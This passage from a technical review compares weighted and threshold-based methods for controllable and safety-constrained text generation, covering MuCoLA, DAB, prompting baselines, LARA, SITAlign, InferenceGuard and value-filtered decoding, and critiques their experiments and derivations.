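The evidence for MuCoCO has similar limits. Kumar and colleagues used it to rewrite 1,312 informal sentences in a formal style. Thresholds on formality and two similarity measures raised the share of formal outputs from 78% to 92%, with slightly better fluency and similarity to the source. FUDGE reached 85%. In French-to-English translation, a formality threshold alone made 30% of the outputs formal but lowered BLEU from 42.1 to 37.5. Adding a similarity threshold raised BLEU to 39.8 but reduced the formal share to 23%. The thresholds did not remove the trade-off between formality and BLEU, and a separate classifier still rated most translations as not formal. Neither benchmark compared MuCoCO with a fixed-weight version. The only such comparison is the single translation discussed earlier.

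### Conflicting requirements and running time

MuCoLA failed about 90% of the time in a test that required text to satisfy its two sentiment classifiers and include one keyword of the opposite sentiment. Kumar and colleagues attribute the failures to these requirements being incompatible in most cases.

That explanation gives the search too much credit. "The film is never boring" is a positive sentence with a negative word in it, and similar sentences exist for most such words. Either the classifiers misjudge these sentences or the sampler can't find them. A fixed weight wouldn't solve either problem and would hide the failure by returning a text that meets only one of the requirements, whereas thresholds make the failure detectable.

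Kumar and colleagues estimate that MuCoLA takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation, which also slows research. On one GPU, with 20 texts in parallel, Liu and colleagues measured 0.8 tokens per second for MuCoLA, 2.0 for COLD and 13.8 for BOLT. At MuCoLA's speed, generating the five million tokens of the main toxicity test would take 72 days. Testing even one threshold on 100 prompts would take 17 hours, which may be why the threshold test was so small.

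### Is the sampler the real problem?

Pynadath and Zhang blame continuous sampling more than badly chosen weights, because a gradient step moves a vector only slightly and often changes the text little or not at all. The search therefore reaches few of the texts that might be both fluent and acceptable.

The DAB method makes larger moves, since it can change a position to a very different word in one step. It uses the classifier's gradient to sample a better token from the language model's 250 most likely tokens for that position. After 20 rounds of sampling and rewriting, DAB returns the draft with the best classifier score.

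Pynadath and Zhang tracked DAB and BOLT for 50 steps. DAB changed more tokens per step and tried more different tokens at each position. BOLT's perplexity got worse the longer it ran, while DAB's stayed stable. DAB controlled sentiment better than BOLT, at 89% against 75%, with only slightly higher perplexity. The two methods produced the same share of toxic texts, but DAB lowered the average worst toxicity score from 0.264 to 0.211.

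BOLT also searches a continuous space, yet its text was far more fluent than COLD's or MuCoLA's in the same tests, so their lower fluency can't be blamed on continuous sampling alone. BOLT and DAB are probably fluent mainly because the language model writes every draft from left to right in both methods. Discrete sampling is a better explanation for DAB's stronger control. But DAB also uses a different classifier score from BOLT, the difference between two logits instead of a log-probability. Pynadath and Zhang report that using this score in BOLT didn't substantially help.

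Weights still matter in DAB. When Pynadath and Zhang raised the weight on its bias, control improved and fluency fell, as in any weighted method. But perplexity remained reasonable even when the bias was twice as large as the language model's logits, so a poorly chosen weight does less damage. Pynadath and Zhang did not test DAB with several requirements at once, when weights are hardest to choose.

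The clearest evidence for their general point is still Du and colleagues' restaurant-review test, where a better sampler greatly improved control with the same weighted energy. MuCoLA's results also support it, because MuCoLA has no fixed weights to tune but still balances fluency and control poorly in other groups' tests.

DAB was about 2.4 times as fast as BOLT per round, at 23.2 tokens per second against 9.5. Pynadath and Zhang used the extra speed to run about twice as many rounds of DAB, so its results above took roughly as long to produce as BOLT's.

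Some newer work uses no gradients. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that samples several responses from an unmodified language model, scores them with a reward model and uses the results to normalize later scores. It then repeatedly cuts the current response at some point, regenerates the rest with the language model, and accepts or rejects the new version as a whole. The language model generates all the text, and the reward model doesn't need to share the language model's embeddings. The older methods remain in use as baselines, for example in *C³TG* (2025), which controls several attributes at once.

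### Simply asking the model

Models trained to follow instructions offer a much simpler alternative. Ashok and Póczos added a request such as "Make the output nontoxic" to the prompt and compared the results with those of several steering methods. They used 50 prompts per task, and three people rated each output from 1 to 10. These are the results for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, together with texts that the paper's first author wrote:

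| Method | Nontoxic | Fluency | Positive sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 7.92 | 7.54 | 8.04 | 7.48 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 7.86 | 7.66 | 8.11 | 7.44 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.61 | 7.49 | 7.10 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.24 |

The instruction did about as well as the human writer and better than the steering methods. The pattern was similar with two other 7-billion-parameter models. Some countable requirements were harder. On one set of prompts, Mistral wrote exactly five words only 12% of the time when asked to, and none of the methods tested there produced a text with exactly two verbs. These models are from 2023, so their failures at counting are weak evidence about current ones.

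Ashok and Póczos left energy-based methods out of the comparison, partly because MuCoLA and BOLT need classifiers that share the language model's embeddings, and several 7-billion-parameter models would not fit on their machines. The study therefore doesn't directly show that prompting beats COLD or MuCoLA, but anyone who wants nontoxic text from an instruction-tuned model should try an instruction first.

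An instruction can replace a weight, but a threshold is still needed. "Make the output nontoxic" doesn't specify how much toxicity is acceptable, and the model may not comply. A classifier can still score the finished text, and the system can generate another version if the score doesn't meet the threshold.

### The missing experiment

None of these papers compares well-tuned weights with thresholds while keeping everything else the same. Such an experiment would use one language model, one set of classifiers and one sampler, preferably a sampler with an acceptance test. It would need four versions:

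- fixed weights, tuned on separate prompts
- multipliers that adjust until the text meets the thresholds
- fixed weights, with a final check that discards texts above the thresholds
- unsteered generation with the same final check

The last two versions are important because much of the benefit of a threshold may come from the final check. Every version should get the same total computing time, including tuning. The multipliers should change only between blocks of sampling steps, because an acceptance test requires a fixed energy.

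The researchers should then compare fluency and diversity at the same level of control. If the multipliers leave 2% of outputs above a toxicity of 0.1, the researchers should choose the weight that also leaves 2% and see which texts are better. The COLD and MuCoLA tests compare each method at its default setting, so a difference in results could come from the method or from the setting. A separate classifier and human raters should judge the outputs, and the researchers should report how often each version fails to return a text.

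The second half of the experiment would test the main practical argument for thresholds, that they don't need retuning. The researchers would keep all the settings fixed while they changed the text length from 20 to 50 tokens, then switched to a classifier with a different scale, then added another score. If supporters of thresholds are right, the tuned weights should do about as well as the multipliers at first and fall behind after each change.

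The test also needs about 1,600 prompts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between MuCoLA's rate of 8.8% and DExperts' 11.8%. At MuCoLA's measured speed, generating 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt would take about 12 days on one GPU for each setting.

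## Calculating the weight from the threshold

MuCoLA adjusts its multipliers separately for each text. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use an ordinary weighted score but calculate the weight from a threshold, either once in advance or with a short formula at each token.

These methods steer chat models using two scoring models. A reward model scores each response's helpfulness as r (higher is better), and a cost model scores its harmfulness as c (lower is better). Developers usually train both on pairs of responses that people have compared.

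The simplest way to use such scores is best-of-N, which samples N complete responses from the unmodified language model and returns the one with the highest score. When N is large, best-of-N tends to pick responses that the reward model overrates, a known weakness that Sriraman and Block (2026) discuss in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

### One weight for all prompts

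LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, scores each response by r − λc. The user sets a threshold ε on the average cost, and LARA calculates λ. The underlying problem is to find the distribution R that maximizes

mean(r) − β · KL(R‖P), subject to mean(c) ≤ ε

Here P is the unmodified language model, and the means cover all prompts and responses. The constant β sets how much helpfulness must improve to justify each nat of divergence from P. For any given λ, the best distribution is an exponential tilt:

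R_λ(y | x) = P(y | x) · exp((r − λc)/β) / Z_x(λ)

With r = 0 and β = 1, this is the same tilt as in the earlier examples. The normalizing constant Z_x(λ) is the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the language model's responses to prompt x. The right λ minimizes the dual function

g(λ) = β · mean_x( log Z_x(λ) ) + λε

The derivative of g is ε minus the average cost under R_λ, so it is zero when the average cost equals the threshold. The second derivative is the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance is never negative, so g is convex and the average cost never rises as λ increases. Raising λ by δ multiplies each response's probability by exp(−δc/β) before renormalization, which moves probability from high-cost responses to low-cost ones.

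Binary search can find λ. LARA samples responses to a set of calibration prompts and scores them once. For each λ it tries, it reweights the stored responses and calculates their average cost without generating new text. Minimum error rate training similarly saves computation by reusing its candidate lists.

The search is easy to follow with the three texts U, V and W, which have toxicities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.60 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let the cost be the toxicity, with r = 0, β = 1 and a threshold of 0.1. The unweighted average is 0.154, so some penalty is necessary. If the search covers weights from 0 to 4, it begins like this:

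| λ tried | Average toxicity | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | Lower λ |
| 1 | 0.112 | Raise λ |
| 1.5 | 0.096 | Lower λ |
| 1.25 | 0.103 | Raise λ |
| 1.375 | 0.099 | Lower λ |

After a few more steps, the search converges on a weight of about 1.36. W, which has a toxicity of 0.6, still makes up about 10% of the outputs because the threshold applies only to the average toxicity.

If the classifier reports toxicity in percent, the scores become 2, 8 and 60, and the threshold becomes 10. The search then returns a weight of 0.0136, which leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so the user doesn't have to correct the weight by hand.

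LARA calculates only one of the two weights in its objective. The user still has to choose β, which sets the balance between helpfulness and staying close to the language model.

### The best of N is not a sample from the tilt

The LARA paper states that the guarantee on average cost applies directly to best-of-N. This is true only if best-of-N gives roughly the same distribution as the tilt, and the two can be very different.

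In the three-text example, all rewards are zero, so best-of-20 picks the least toxic sample at any positive λ, whether 1.36 or 100. The chance that none of the 20 samples is U is less than one in a million, so best-of-20 almost always returns U, and the average toxicity is 0.02 instead of 0.1.

The mismatch arises because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. As Sriraman and Block note, multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change which response it selects. Halving β, however, makes the tilt much more selective. If β is very small, the tilt puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring response in each stored set, so the calibration describes best-of-N well if N equals the number of stored responses per prompt. The LARA paper warns against using a smaller N than in calibration.

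A practitioner can avoid the mismatch in two ways. One is to sample N responses and choose one at random with probability proportional to exp((r − λc)/β), which approximates the tilt. The other is to calibrate best-of-N itself by picking the top-scoring stored response to each prompt and averaging the costs of the selected responses. Raising λ never raises the cost of the selected response, so binary search still works.

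### What LARA's experiments show

The LARA experiments used two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, after fine-tuning on instructions. The researchers trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset of responses with human judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness. They calibrated λ on 2,000 BeaverTails prompts with 20 responses each and then used best-of-20. For Llama, they tried a range of thresholds:

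| Threshold on average cost | Calculated λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None exists | – |

The average cost met every feasible threshold, usually by about 0.13. The table also shows why weights are hard to choose by hand. Tightening the threshold from −4.00 to −4.25 nearly triples λ, and tightening it by another 0.25 multiplies λ by ten. Someone trying weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 would have no reason to expect the next useful value to be 17.

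The thresholds don't correspond to any known level of safety. The researchers used a lower threshold for Llama (−4) than for Qwen (0.8) because Llama's average cost was already low. They describe training the cost model only on comparisons, and adding a constant to every cost would fit those comparisons equally well. A cost of −4 therefore has no meaning until someone checks it against human judgments. The experiment shows that the search can hit a target, but not whether the target is a good one.

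The researchers then compared three weights for Llama on 1,024 test prompts: zero, the calculated 0.6, and a deliberately excessive 2.0. They judged the responses with published 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models. The calculated weight gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the language model unchanged, though Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better.

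When GPT-4o-mini judged the same responses, the three weights gave almost the same results. The LARA paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. But GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings did improve when the researchers raised λ in three token-level methods. A simpler explanation is that changing λ in best-of-20 made little difference except to a cost model's scores.

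The comparison also doesn't show that LARA finds a better weight than a person would, since the only alternatives tested were no penalty and a deliberately large one. Someone who tried a dozen weights on the stored responses would probably also have ended up near 0.6. Calculating the weight saves that work and makes it easy to recalibrate after changing the model or classifier.

### How accurate the calculated weight is

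The LARA paper proves a bound on the error in λ that shrinks as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the bound is far too loose to be useful. Suppose that r and c lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 1, and β = 1. With 2,000 prompts, 20 responses per prompt and 95% confidence, the part of the bound due to the number of prompts is about 0.2, and the part due to the number of responses is about 345. The bound can apply only if the total is below 0.5. Reducing the second part to 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt. The costs achieved in the experiment are much better evidence that the calibration works.

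To be cautious, the researchers used a bootstrap. They drew 10,000 new calibration sets at random from the original one, calculated λ for each, and used the 97.5th percentile. This took about two minutes. The bootstrap mainly protects against chance variation. The researchers recommend it as protection against differences between calibration prompts and the prompts that users send, but resampling the same prompts cannot reveal a kind of prompt that the calibration set doesn't contain.

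Such differences can break the guarantee. Suppose users send a more provocative prompt, for which the language model gives U, V and W probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. With the old λ of 1.36, the average toxicity is 0.22, more than twice the threshold, and W makes up 32% of the outputs. An operator needs to track the average toxicity of real outputs and recalibrate on recent prompts when it drifts.

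### Using the weight token by token

Methods that steer each token can also use LARA's score. Like other left-to-right methods, they only approximate the tilt, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the calculated λ is only a reasonable starting value.

The researchers tested three such methods, which differ in how they score an unfinished response:

- ARGS applies a reward model trained on complete responses.
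- PARGS trains a reward model on partial responses, assuming that the beginning of a preferred response is also preferable.
- CD-Q trains a model to predict the reward that the finished response will get.

The 7-billion-parameter scoring models rated text from all three methods as less helpful but more harmless than text from the fine-tuned model without steering. CD-Q was the most harmless, and GPT-4o-mini also rated it the best of the three. This fits the earlier point about FUDGE, since a classifier that predicts how a text will turn out is better suited to steering than one designed for finished text.

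### SITAlign's weight for every token

SITAlign, from *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, calculates a new multiplier at every token. For each of ten likely next tokens, it uses completions from a baseline model to estimate how helpful and harmless the finished response would be. It then looks for the next-token probabilities that maximize expected helpfulness, minus a penalty for moving away from the baseline, while keeping expected harmlessness above a threshold.

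A binary search at every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation of the dual function near λ = 0. For a single cost with r = 0, the standard approximation is

λ ≈ β · (mean cost − ε) / variance of the cost

In the three-text example, this approximation gives a λ of 1.07 instead of 1.36, and an average toxicity of 0.109 instead of 0.1. It is fairly good here because the threshold is close to the unweighted average, but it gets worse as the required λ moves further from zero.

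The formula printed in the paper is less accurate because its derivation approximates Z, while the dual function contains log Z. With β = 1, this amounts to dividing by the mean of the squared cost instead of the variance. The example then gives a λ of 0.73 and an average toxicity of 0.122.

The error can be much larger for scores far from zero. SITAlign's harmlessness scores ranged from −36 to 0, with a threshold of −12. Suppose the candidate tokens have an average harmlessness of −13 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard approximation gives a multiplier of 1, while the printed formula gives 1/170, or about 0.006. Adding 13 to every score and to the threshold would leave the requirement unchanged, but the two formulas would then agree. Anyone reimplementing SITAlign should use the variance.

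The paper's bound on the error from approximating λ doesn't reveal this problem. The proof assumes only that neither the approximate nor the exact multiplier exceeds some maximum size, so the bound would hold equally well for a multiplier chosen at random within that limit.

### Did SITAlign meet its thresholds?

In the main test, GPT-4 compared each method's responses to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with those of a baseline model. The win-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged the method's response at least as good as the baseline's. On helpfulness, SITAlign's rate was 22.3 percentage points higher than that of MOD, a decoding method that combines several objectives with fixed weights.

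MOD's responses were more harmless, however. SITAlign's threshold allowed it to give up harmlessness for helpfulness, while MOD's weights favoured harmlessness. With different weights, MOD might have matched SITAlign on both measures. A fair test would have adjusted MOD's weights until the two methods were equally harmless and then compared their helpfulness.

The results also don't show how many responses met the threshold of −12. The researchers instead checked that the win-tie rate for harmlessness reached 50%, the rate they had observed with that threshold. At that rate, GPT-4 judged half of the responses to be less harmless than the baseline's, and a tie counts as a success even when the baseline response is harmful. In a separate test, stricter thresholds made responses somewhat more harmless and less helpful, so the threshold influences the output.

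Even with an exact multiplier, the requirement applies only to the expected harmlessness over possible next tokens, so the system can still draw a token that leads to a harmful response.

### A penalty that starts at the threshold

Reranking can enforce a per-output threshold with Peng and colleagues' rectified cost:

r − λ · max(c − ε, 0)

Acceptable responses are ranked by helpfulness alone. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 10 and the weight λ is 1,000. A response that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.01 is penalized by more than 10 points, so it scores below every acceptable response. The weight doesn't need careful tuning as long as it is large enough.

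This score can also select text B, the compromise that no weight on toxicity could select. With a threshold of 0.5, the energies of texts A, B and C become 60 + 0.4λ, 66 and 70, so B has the lowest energy at any weight λ above 15.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses the same kind of penalty in training, but applies it to the average cost. It proves that a fixed weight can keep the average within any chosen margin of the threshold; a smaller margin requires a larger weight. Since the penalty depends on the average, individual responses can still exceed the threshold. In reranking, the system can apply the penalty to each response, but if all N candidates are unacceptable, it will still return one of them unless it can decline.

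### A budget for each response

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, an algorithm that gives each response a harm budget starting at 10. The algorithm subtracts each new piece of text's harm score from the budget, and a response that uses up its budget gets a very large penalty.

Ji and colleagues prove that this can make responses safe "almost surely", meaning with probability one. If the penalty is infinite and a violating response has any chance of appearing, the expected penalty is also infinite. A policy with a finite expected penalty therefore has no chance of violating the budget. The theorem assumes that an optimal policy of this kind exists and that the system uses it.

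In practice, InferenceGuard searches for good responses with a large but finite penalty. In the main setting, it generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter, and repeats. A small critic network predicts whether each partial response will stay within budget. If no continuation looks acceptable after two attempts, the search proceeds with the continuations it has, so the final response can exceed the budget.

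The tests used PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and two 7-billion-parameter models. Beaver already had safety training, and all of its responses stayed within budget with InferenceGuard and the critic, compared with 76% without steering. The results for Alpaca, which had no safety training, include a comparison of weights with thresholds:

| Method | Helpfulness | Average cost | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
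| Unsteered | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% |
| Best-of-500, λ = 5 | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.2% |
| Best-of-500, λ = 10 | 5.51 | −1.44 | 54.0% |
| Best-of-500, budget rule | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% |

The three best-of-500 rows come closest to the missing experiment because they use the same sampler and number of candidates. Selecting by the budget produced more compliant and more helpful responses, even though their average cost was higher. The weighted score keeps rewarding lower costs in responses that are already acceptable, at the expense of helpfulness. Doubling λ reduced helpfulness by 0.53 but raised compliance by less than two percentage points.

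Part of the gap may come from how Ji and colleagues measured cost. A very large λ selects the candidate with the lowest cost, which should be within budget whenever any candidate is. Yet compliance at λ = 10 was 12 points below that of the budget rule, and 70% of unsteered responses exceeded a budget of 10 although their average cost was only 1.33. The cost column and the budget therefore probably refer to different quantities. If the weighted score used the quantity in the cost column, it was partly optimizing a quantity other than the one the budget limits.

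The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, but several averages in the table are negative. If negative costs add to the budget, a harmless opening can leave room for a harmful passage later, which would be safety compensation within a single response. An implementation should therefore count negative costs as zero.

InferenceGuard's search takes 71 seconds per response for Alpaca, compared with 1.1 seconds without steering. The same cost model guided the search and measured compliance, so the results don't show how many responses a person would consider safe.

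### Filtering tokens by the chance of a safe ending

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to each token. For each candidate token, a small network estimates V, the probability that the finished response will be safe if the language model continues normally after that token. The system rejects any token for which V is below a chosen threshold v and leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens unchanged.

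Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact values of V, the chance of a safe ending never falls below v. Their definitions imply a stronger guarantee, that any positive v would then make every output safe. V is either 0 or 1 for a finished response, so the last token can pass only if the response is safe. V before a token is the average of its values afterwards, so if V is at least v now, at least one next token keeps it there and decoding can continue. In practice, v provides a margin for errors in the estimates.

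The filter doesn't reproduce the language model's own distribution of acceptable strings. In the earlier two-letter example, the first letter is "a" 90% of the time, and V is 0.01 after "a" and 0.99 after "b", so 8% of acceptable strings should start with "a". A threshold of 0.5 removes all of these strings, while a threshold of 0.005 lets 90% of outputs start with "a". Multiplying each token's probability by V, as FUDGE does, would give the correct 8% if V were exact. The filter's advantage is that an error in V has no effect unless it moves a token across the threshold.

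With estimated values, Einbinder and colleagues can guarantee only a limit on unnecessary interventions. They adjust v on held-out safe responses so that the filter interferes with at most a chosen share of responses that would have been safe without it. This protects the quality of harmless responses but doesn't limit how many harmful ones get through. If none of the sampled tokens passes, the system uses the one with the highest estimated V.

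On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 76% to 93.5%, while a token-level exponential tilt with a weight of 0.2 raised it to 79.5%. This comparison favours the filter, because 0.2 was the weakest of the five weights the researchers tried elsewhere, and the filter's setting allowed it to interfere with up to 85% of safe responses. Their tests over the full range of settings are more convincing, and in those the filter's responses stayed closer to the original model's at similar levels of safety. The same Llama model labelled the training data and judged harmlessness, so an independent judge might find a smaller improvement.

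### What each method promises

*C-SafeGen* (2026) offers another kind of guarantee by calculating an upper limit on the safety risk of a particular model configuration. The limit holds with high probability under stated assumptions. The paper also includes a decoding algorithm that enforces safety constraints during generation. An operator can use the limit to judge how often to expect failures, but not to identify which responses will fail.

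| Method | What the threshold limits | What the theory promises | How a harmful response can still appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARA | Average cost over prompts and responses | The average meets the threshold if the system samples from the tilt with the exact λ | Low-cost responses offset it |
| SITAlign | Expected score at each token | No limit on violations by finished responses | The system draws a bad token, or the multiplier is too small |
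| InferenceGuard | Total cost of each response | No violations under an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty | The search finds no acceptable response |
| Value filter | Estimated chance of a safe ending | No harmful responses if the estimates are exact | The estimates are wrong, or no sampled token passes |

If the system adds the final check recommended earlier and declines to answer when a response fails it, the methods differ mainly in how often they decline. On the Alpaca test, InferenceGuard would decline 9% of requests, best-of-500 with the budget rule 34%, and best-of-500 with a weight of 10 about 46%.
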